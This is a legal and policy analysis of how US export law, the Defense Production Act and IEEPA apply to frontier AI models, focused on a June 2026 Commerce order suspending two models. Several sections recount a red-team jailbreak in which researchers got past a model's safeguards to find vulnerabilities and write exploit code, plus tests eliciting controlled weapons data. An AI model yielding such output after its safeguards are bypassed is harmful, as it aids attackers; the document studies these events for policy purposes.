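However, the press release did not repeal the regulation. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS removed ECCN 4E091, the entry for weights, only on 19 November 2026. The Harvard Law Review essay treats the rule as rescinded in May 2025, but the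 entry was still in the regulations, unenforced, when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026. Enforcing it would not have helped Commerce much, because it covered transfers of weights and most customers never received weights.

BIS may still add other controls. On 4 June 2026 it sent the White House an interim rule on "critical technologies" under section 1758. The rule's public description does not mention AI.

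### One model, five situations

Suppose a company in San Francisco has trained a model that is good at engineering and at finding flaws in software. BIS has not listed the model or written to the company about it. The table shows how the export rules apply to five things the company might do. Two of the readings come from Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) and Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*.

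| What happens | Is it an export? | On whose reading |
|---|---|---|
| The company posts the weights for anyone to download | Generally no | Institute for Law & AI |
| It sends the weights to a German firm | Yes | BIS |
| A customer in Germany uses the model through an API | Disputed | BIS's earlier opinions point to no, the June 2026 order to yes |
| A German employee in California uses the model | Probably yes with access to the weights, disputed without | Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein |
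| The model gives a foreign user controlled technical data | Yes | Just Security |

Sending the weights to the German firm is an export, but it probably doesn't need a licence. With ECCN 4E091 gone, the company would mainly have to check whether the firm is on the Entity List and whether it plans a prohibited use. BIS could require a licence within a day by sending the company a letter.

The German employee's case depends partly on whether weights count as technology or as software. The "E" in 4E091 is the control list's code for technology, so BIS put weights in a category that the deemed-export rule covers. Rozenshtein also considers weights the technology itself. But weights resemble object code, so a company could argue that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover them. That argument is somewhat stronger now that BIS has removed 4E091.

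Many researchers at AI companies are foreign, and Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could lock out some of the people needed to fix the problems that worry the government. An article in Just Security argues that companies can manage the risk with a *technology control plan*, which universities and defence contractors already use. Such a plan includes staff screening, limits on access and logs of how employees use internal models.

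The deemed-export rule could also affect the company's customers. For example, a New York bank might build the model into a tool for its staff, some of whom are foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies in June to check for such indirect use, including automated systems that pass requests to a controlled model. If each request is an export, the bank has to know the nationality of everyone who uses the model, even indirectly.

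### Why published weights are generally exempt

The EAR's exemption for published software and information applies when the owner has made the material "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The exemption exists because controlling material that anyone can get would be futile and would interfere with research and public debate.

Oddly, a San Francisco company makes an export if it sends its model's weights privately to one German firm, but generally not if it posts them for anyone, including that firm, to download.

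Some open-weight licences limit who may use a model or how they may share copies, which could complicate the exemption. BIS could argue that a model under such a licence is not available without restrictions. A developer could reply that conditions on use are different from limits on passing the model on. The exemption is safest for a model with a permissive licence.

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might also have relied on this exemption in June. That seems doubtful, because the company had not let the public download either model, and offering a service to the public does not by itself publish the software behind it.

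BIS could also narrow the exemption for weights, as it did for encryption software and printable gun files. Developers would then have a First Amendment claim against the rule. The rule would bind only people subject to American law, so it usually wouldn't apply to a Chinese company that trained a model in China and posted it there.

### Where controls might still work

Khawam argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (September 2026) that export controls can still work after developers publish a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. On this view, officials should look for something else that a dangerous user needs, rather than ask how to recall the weights.

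Computing hardware is the most obvious thing to control, because a large model is of limited use without it. The government already controls exports of advanced chips, but for years a Chinese company could rent time on the same chips in a data centre in another country. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) made certain chip exports to China conditional on the buyer screening its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

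BIS went further on 19 November. Under the new rule, a company needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS feared buyers would divert them.

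BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, that many chips would need about ten years to perform $10^{26}$ operations. The limit is therefore far below what training a frontier model requires, and it could also catch a data centre that runs an existing open-weight model for many Chinese customers. Operators are not allowed to split the work among linked data centres to stay under the limit.

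Export rules may also restrict technical help. An American engineer who helps a foreign military intelligence agency adapt a published model may need a licence under the rule on support, even though the weights are exempt. But this would hinder the agency only if it needed American help, and many other countries have capable engineers.

### Whether remote use is an export

BIS considered a similar question in 2009, when it issued an opinion that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS also did not treat foreigners' remote use of software on American servers as an export, as long as they could not download the software and did not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology.

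An API fits this description well, because the customer never sees the weights, the source code or the model's design. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a "release" of technology requires that the user be able to learn something about the technology itself, and that the mere possibility of access is not enough.

The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the government's side in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026), writing that export controls have always reached intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is just the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a good argument that BIS may control the model, but it does not establish that BIS may control each answer, because a customer who receives an answer does not receive the model.

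Distillation could fill that gap. Anthropic has warned that Chinese labs use distillation to copy its models' abilities, and the government could argue that enough of a model's answers amount to a transfer of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with object code, which the deemed-export rule does not cover even though a skilled engineer can, with a lot of work, recover something like source code from it.

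The comparison is fair but not decisive, because BIS chose to leave out object code when it wrote its rules and could have done otherwise. Distillation also requires a huge number of answers, which is a bigger problem for the government. The risk of distillation might justify limits on customers who behave like a rival lab, but it is a poor reason to cut off a Canadian lawyer who asks ten questions a day.

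The November rule also fits the older view better. To stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, BIS put a condition on the export of the chips rather than redefining remote use as an export. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position without entirely reversing it. But Morrison Foerster reports that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements, so BIS may be preparing to argue that its old opinions never protected as much as companies thought.

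In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill had evidently not become law by mid-November, when BIS had to address rented chips by regulation. Rozenshtein infers from the House vote that existing law does not clearly cover remote use. That inference is reasonable, but the vote is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

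Even if the Senate passed the Act, BIS would probably still have to list a model or send its developer a letter, because the Act applies to technology that is already controlled. In June, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

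### When a model's answer is controlled

A model can produce controlled information even if using the model is not an export. Under the EAR, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The ITAR define technical data about weapons in a similar way. Just Security argues that the rules clearly cover a model's answers, since neither definition depends on who or what wrote the information.

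The Law Reform Institute, whose researchers wrote the Just Security article, worked with an ITAR expert to test whether AI models produce controlled technical data. They asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions about several kinds of weapons and military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably be controlled in at least one category. The researchers did not try to get around the models' safeguards, so a determined user could probably have got more.

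The test was a proof of concept, and nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right. This also leaves some doubt about the legal result, because a wrong answer is hardly "necessary" for making a weapon. But the problem would be real even if the models were right only occasionally.

The exemption for published information covers many of a model's answers, because models learn largely from public text. A paragraph repeated from a textbook would be exempt, but a design that nobody has published may not be, even if the model only combined scattered facts to produce it. Giving the design privately to one customer does not count as publishing it. The ITAR exemption is also narrower than the EAR's, because the ITAR lists the specific ways in which information can become public.

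A Just Security article argues that the company running the model is the exporter, because it controls access and the foreign user is the recipient. Civil liability for export violations does not depend on fault, so a company could be liable even if a user tricked its model into answering.

Companies would find it very hard to classify every chatbot response under export rules. Experts can spend hours deciding whether a document is controlled, and the answer depends on who receives it. A Canadian in Canada might be allowed to see a drawing that a South African in the United States could see only with a licence. A chatbot must respond within seconds, often without information about who is asking. Just Security recommends that officials concentrate on the most sensitive subjects and consider whether foreign models can already give the same answers. That seems more realistic than expecting companies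 to classify every response.

### The legal case for and against the June 2026 order

Commerce's letter to Anthropic, which Bloomberg published on 16 June 2026, required a licence for foreign nationals, wherever they were, to access Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter cited two legal provisions, but neither fits that requirement very well.

The first is an EAR rule on exports for military intelligence in a defined group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The order, however, applied to foreign nationals from every country. The letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve, or why a rule about a few governments justified cutting off civilians from countries outside that group, such as Denmark.

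The second is section 1758, which gives the government a better argument. It allows interim controls on emerging technology, expressly including telling a person that an export needs a licence, so Congress approved this kind of letter. But the provision applies to technology that agencies have identified as essential to national security through a process that includes public comment. If Commerce skipped that process for frontier models, the order has a serious weakness, although the limits on court review might keep a judge from acting on it. The provision also refers to exports, so it does not resolve the dispute over remote use.

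Rozenshtein considered the legal framework at least plausible and suggested that Commerce might base its case on the models' answers. The control list covers technology for developing "intrusion software", with exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. An answer that helped a foreign user write such software might therefore be a controlled export. The government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop those answers and that only a complete ban would suffice. Anthropic and the government disagreed about this.

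The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the letter restricted the models without mentioning specific answers or the controlled items those answers might help someone build. Answers that nobody has requested yet are also hard to describe as released. These objections seem right and suggest that Commerce chose its remedy before working out a legal theory to support it.

The order's legal basis was strongest for foreign employees with direct access to the weights and weakest for ordinary customers. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, challenged the order on 23 June. It argues that neither the 2018 Act nor the EAR treats remote use of a model as a release. It also argues that the models' answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from restrictions under IEEPA. The second argument looks weaker because Commerce relied on a different statute.

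Commerce could have avoided much of this dispute with a narrower order. The rule on support already bars US companies from knowingly providing services to the military intelligence agencies of certain countries, and BIS can enforce it through "is informed" letters. Commerce would not have had to show that answering a prompt is an export. But those agencies would be unlikely to sign up under their own names, so Anthropic would have had to detect them, and the order would not have covered criminals or other foreign governments.

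## The June 2026 export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's order took two AI models offline worldwide within hours. The department lifted it 18 days later, before any court had examined its legal basis.

### Before the order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations use such models to find and patch software flaws.

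Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous. The company said at launch that it probably could not stop every *jailbreak* (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards). It expected most to be narrow, unlocking one kind of behaviour, and worried most about universal jailbreaks, which would unlock many kinds. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June.

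Officials already distrusted Anthropic, partly because of a dispute with the Pentagon and an earlier Mythos model, released in April. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved 111 organisations for access to that model, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak may therefore have triggered the order without being the only reason for it.

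### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in the days after its release. Its researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it during a White House call on another subject, and officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. The Financial Times reported that he had raised only these broader concerns, not the Fable 5 finding.

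On Friday officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Anthropic kept the models online. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

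The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick to say that the letter meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Commerce thus used a restriction on foreigners to withdraw the models from Americans as well, although export law gives it no direct power to do that.

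### How serious the flaw was

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the jailbreak as giving users a working cyber weapon. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. We Got This Covered, citing Politico, reported that a senior White House official said the NSA had verified Amazon's findings. If the Fox report was right, the jailbreak was dangerous, because only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5.

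In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the flaws in the demonstration it had seen as minor, relatively simple and already known. It later gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the same attack demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result.

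Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes her account, which supports Anthropic. Amazon's researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused their direct request, and they needed several manual steps to get from its later answers to a usable result. Moussouris thought none of this should have led to an export control. Other security experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same problem.

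Even if weaker models can do everything in the demonstration, the same technique might have worked on harder tasks. Thezvi, who sides with Anthropic on this point, suggests testing whether the technique gets Fable 5 to exploit an unpatched flaw in real software that Mythos can exploit and weaker models cannot. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published account covers only the tasks in Amazon's report. The NSA's evidence is not public. Anthropic's description of the demonstration is fairly well supported, but the technique's wider danger is harder to judge.

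The government also gave more than one reason for acting. On the day of the order, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own national security systems (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). That concern would justify delaying any model with strong hacking abilities, whether or not it had a jailbreak, and a better classifier would not address it.

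### Whether Anthropic refused to act

The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. Most of the claims in the table come from unnamed people who spoke to Fox Business or Axios, some of them for *They screwed us* (2026). IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes the official's remark about hours of begging from Politico.

| Question | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
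|---|---|---|
| Did the government agree to the release? | Officials tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and failed | The government explicitly approved Fable 5's release |
| How much warning did Anthropic get? | Officials begged it "for hours" to cooperate | The first call gave no details, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes |
| Did it refuse to fix the problem? | It brushed off the concerns | It never refused |
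| Could officials reach Amodei? | The company said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |

Both sides may be partly right about the refusal. Anthropic could have been willing to work on a fix but unwilling to withdraw the model in the meantime. This would fit its public argument that a narrow jailbreak should not be "cause for recalling a commercial model". Officials who wanted the model offline that afternoon may have taken an offer to keep working on a fix as a refusal.

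Thezvi thinks the government's technical case was nonsense, but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable 5 down while disputing it. That would have been a political concession rather than a legal duty, because no licence was required until the letter arrived.

### How the order ended

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. A US official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to show it had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, disagreed and asked for more fixes.

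On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which ended the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense if officials cared mostly about who the users were, because they could check a list of organisations but not the public.

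A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users around the world on 1 July. Anthropic was still discussing with the government when to restore Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

The main technical change was a new classifier trained to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

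A 99% block rate is less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, a person who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Real attempts are not independent, and a hundred in a row might attract attention, since Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate misuse. The company also says the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure applies only to the reported technique and does not measure how well the classifier handles a new one.

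The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, so outsiders cannot work out how much usefulness it gave up for the extra protection.

Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported CAISI's view accurately, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified an emergency order. But the official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI had rejected Anthropic's first attempt at a fix.

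Anthropic also made several commitments to the government, some of which continued work it was already doing:

- It will give designated agencies earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that the agencies can test both before a broad release.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
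- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Separately, Anthropic began drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Under the draft, a jailbreak's rating depends on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's finding would rate low on how much it adds to existing tools. A company has an interest in a scale that makes its own problems look minor. Still, an agreed scale would have helped in June, when officials and Anthropic had no common way to describe how serious the jailbreak was.

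### What the order prevented

The order stopped people from using this jailbreak on Fable 5 for 18 days, and it probably got the new classifier built sooner. It is much less clear whether the order prevented any attacks. Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a concerning jailbreak that led to a harmful result, and officials' public complaints were about what the jailbreak made possible.

If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have done the same things that evening with GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, and the order prevented almost nothing. If the technique did unlock Mythos-level hacking, the order temporarily removed a capability that no other public model offered. The public evidence favours the first possibility, but Amazon's test was too easy to rule out the second.

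Commerce did not restrict comparable models from other companies, which makes the order harder to defend as a security measure. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Commerce whether the ability that worried officials was unique to Anthropic's models, and whether the department had tested every model against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, which the department had not explained publicly.

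The order may also have helped attackers a little by taking Mythos 5 away from defenders. Thezvi argues that there was no security reason to include it, since the jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards and only trusted partners had Mythos 5. Some of those partners had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities in their own systems, and they lost at least two weeks of that work. The government could reply that it was already worried about which foreign organisations had access to Mythos, but that wouldn't explain why the order shut out American companies too.

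### What it cost

Legion, an ordinary American customer of Anthropic, sued over the order. It is a San Jose company whose drafting and case-management tools for lawyers run on Anthropic's models. Its complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Plaintiffs seeking an urgent injunction have to argue irreparable harm, so this wording is not a neutral measure of the damage. But Legion did lose access to a product it depended on, without warning and because of a problem it had nothing to do with.

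The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from working with either model until the letter of 26 June, so for two weeks they could not help fix the problem that had prompted the order.

The order also applied to allied governments. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, lost access while it was evaluating Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, so the order cut off one of the few outside organisations able to check them. Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British people and companies. The administration refused, and one official called the idea of exempting any country "completely illogical", according to a press report that thezvi quotes.

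The order seems to have hurt Anthropic's finances only briefly. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, a newspaper article, reports that the company's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which tracks spending by American businesses, found that 43.5% of them paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June.

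No figures have turned up on how many users switched to other models while Fable 5 was offline. Ramp's number is a poor substitute because it would still count a company as an Anthropic customer if it moved half its work to OpenAI but kept a Claude subscription. The number also leaves out foreign customers, who had the most reason to leave. Fable 5's later sales are no better a measure, because Anthropic released the cheaper Opus 5 in late July and businesses were soon spending more on it than on Fable 5.

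There is some anecdotal evidence of switching. The security expert Alex Stamos told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States and setting up open-weight models. Stamos was not neutral, since he had written the experts' letter against the order, but customers who have seen a model disappear in one evening have good reason to pay for a second supplier, even if the first model comes back.

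That loss of trust is the hardest harm to measure and may turn out to be the largest. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, said the order undermined the government's own programme to promote American AI abroad. Anthropic now warns investors about the same risk. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus for selling shares to the public lists the June restrictions among events that could recur and damage its reputation. Companies tend to include every conceivable risk in such documents, but the June restrictions had already been imposed when Anthropic listed them.

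### Why no court ruled on the order

Anthropic had the most obvious grounds to sue but chose to negotiate. It was already in court over the Pentagon dispute, and it needed officials' approval to get its models back. Thezvi guessed that the company would probably win if a judge considered the merits, but that it would be difficult to get that far and the White House might take a lawsuit as a declaration of war. When Legion sued, Anthropic offered only an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership".

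Legion asked the federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction. Commerce lifted the controls seven days later, well within the 60 days the government normally has to answer a complaint. Legion then dropped the case, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

Similarly, the government eased or ended the secrecy order on the Damnjanovics' missile defence and the restrictions on Bernstein's encryption code before a court could finally decide whether they were lawful. Courts sometimes continue to hear such a case if the government could easily impose the restriction again. Legion might have argued this, since Lutnick had reserved the right to adjust the restrictions, but a small company has little reason to keep paying lawyers once it has its software back.

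### Misuse of export law or a necessary power

Some critics object mainly to the law Commerce chose. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", because Congress and Commerce had not designed these rules for AI systems that the public uses remotely.

Others object to how much discretion the order gave officials. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar quoted by thezvi, argues that unlimited discretion is not deregulation, and that it usually leads to a scandal and then to heavier rules. Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, compares an approval process without standards to a beauty contest in which companies compete to please the regulator.

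Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, did little to answer this criticism at a House hearing in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that CAISI, not BIS, carries out such assessments. The State, Defense and Energy departments formally review ordinary licence applications, but they did not formally review this letter because the rules do not require it for "is informed" letters. If the evaluation began with Jassy's call to Bessent, officials had about a day for it. They may have started earlier, given the NSA's existing worries about Mythos, but nobody has published the evaluation or its dates.

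Most of these critics still want the government to be able to act against a dangerous release. Thezvi, who called the order stupid, thinks the White House "absolutely needs the ability" to have such a model taken offline and deserves some deference when it claims an emergency. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Days before the order, Amodei published an essay calling for a power to stop models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

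The administration's best argument is that it had to act quickly. Fable 5 was already available to a huge number of people, and a process with outside assessors and a right to reply could take weeks. If the jailbreak had been as bad as officials believed, that delay would have mattered a great deal. But the need for speed justifies a short suspension more easily than an open-ended one, and the letter applied "until further notice". Commerce could instead have taken Fable 5 offline for a few days, shown Anthropic the evidence and asked independent experts to repeat Amazon's test.

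Kessler told the hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He also said companies now know that BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the voluntary process in the president's June executive order. A developer deciding whether to cooperate has to consider that threat, even though no court has decided whether BIS could lawfully impose such limits again.

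## The Defense Production Act, emergency powers and procurement law

Export law restricts a model only if the model, or access to it, goes to a foreigner. The Defense Production Act (DPA) applies to American companies whoever their customers are, but most of its powers are poorly suited to keeping a product off the market because Congress wrote it to increase the production of goods.

### What the Defense Production Act can order

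The original 1950 Act also let the president requisition property and set prices and wages, but those powers expired in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The surviving powers are easy to invoke, because an order mainly has to serve the "national defense", and Congress has broadened the definition of that term several times. The Institute for Law & AI cites official guidance that the powers cover cyberattacks and pandemics.

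The *priorities* power lets an agency put a rating on a contract, which requires the company to fill that contract before any unrated orders. Orders rated "DX" also come before those rated "DO". During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used this power to get masks and ventilators made on its own timetable.

Suppose the government placed a DX order for all of a developer's spare computing power to test a new model for hacking ability. The developer might have to delay selling API access because it had no machines left to run the model for customers. But posting weights takes almost no computing power, so the same order would not delay an open-weight release.

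The *allocations* power lets the president decide who gets materials, services and facilities. It went unused from the end of the Cold War until April 2020, when President Trump invoked it to keep scarce masks, respirators and gloves in the United States. The Federal Emergency Management Agency then restricted their export. The institute describes two ways to build a partial licensing system from Title I of the Act, which contains both powers. The government could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its safety requirements, or it could order other companies to put different work ahead of dangerous models. The institute calls this unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely.

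The text of the Act is a further obstacle, because it bars the president from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence. Advanced chips could meet that test, but a finished model is hardly scarce, since anyone with the file can copy it.

Title III of the Act provides subsidies, loans and purchase commitments. A developer that took the money might have to accept conditions on testing or security, but it could refuse the money. The current administration has other priorities for these funds. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that Congress set aside $1 billion in 2025 and that the Energy Department has steered it towards coal plants, power lines and a gas pipeline.

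Section 705 lets the president demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Commerce Department has mostly used it to survey industries that matter to defence, and last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. Section 705 is the DPA's most useful power for finding out about a dangerous model before its release, but it does not authorise the president to block the release.

Section 708 allows competitors to make voluntary agreements that the president approves, and gives them a defence against antitrust lawsuits over what they do under those agreements. Companies that jointly decided to hold back a product would normally risk such a lawsuit. The institute suggests that AI developers could use section 708 to share information about dangerous abilities, adopt common safety standards or even pause larger training runs. Section 708 is the part of the Act best suited to holding a model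 back, but no company has to join an agreement.

### The 2023 reporting order

In October 2023 President Biden relied on the DPA in Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies developing or planning to develop very powerful models. A company had to report how it trained the model and protected it from theft, who held the weights, and how the model performed in *red-team* tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

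By 29 January 2024, Commerce had begun requiring reports, but it did not publish the details. That September it proposed a rule for quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce finished the rule. The reporting requirement would not have barred a company from releasing a model that did badly in its tests.

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry groups had questioned whether the order was legal. One argument was that the Act "is about production… not restriction". The institute considered this legally dubious, and it does seem a poor objection to a demand for information. The stronger objection was that section 705 surveys had always been one-off, while this order required reports indefinitely. President George H. W. Bush had complained in 1992 that using section 705 in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the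 lives of Americans". His remark has no legal force, but it shows that concern about section 705 predates its use on AI.

The production argument is much stronger as an objection to using Title I to block a release. Priorities and allocations determine what a company makes first and who gets scarce supplies. An order barring a company from selling a finished product to anyone does neither. In the pandemic, the government used priorities to speed up production and restricted mask exports to keep masks available to Americans.

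In February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to loosen the limits on a frontier model, by making Anthropic supply Claude to the Pentagon without its restrictions on military use. He never carried out the threat. Anthropic would have had a decent argument for refusing, because Commerce's rules let a supplier reject a rated order from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale, and the company could have argued that its usage limits were such terms.

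### Whether the Act is still in force

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. The deadline of 30 September 2025 passed without a renewal, and the Act lapsed until November, when Congress extended it to 30 January 2026. In December a defence bill extended it again, to 30 September 2026.

The next renewal is less well documented. A Senate Appropriations Committee bill text (2026), dated 2 August, contained another extension of the Act, and neighbouring programmes in the same text ran to 11 December. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that a stopgap funding law running to that date was signed in early September. The Energy Department was still announcing new DPA funding in October, so the extension probably survived into the final law. If so, the Act is due to expire again on 11 December 2026. A longer-term bill, described in the Congressional Research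 Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), was pending in August.

If the Act lapsed after one of these short renewals, an AI reporting rule under section 705 would lose its legal basis. Section 708 would remain in force; the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists it among the few provisions that do not expire.

### Emergency powers over foreign transactions

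The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 has a narrower trigger. The president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source is wholly or substantially outside the United States. The president can then block, regulate or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Most American sanctions are based on this law.

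The foreign threat may be the easier requirement to meet, because the government could point to foreign hackers who would use the model, and judges rarely second-guess a declared emergency. Executive Order 14110 used similar reasoning when it directed Commerce to make cloud companies report foreigners who trained large models on American computers. The requirement of a foreign interest is harder to meet, because if a company in California sells API access to a customer in Ohio, there is no obvious foreign property for the president to block.

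Congress also barred the president from using IEEPA to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials, such as books, films and news feeds. Another exemption protects personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

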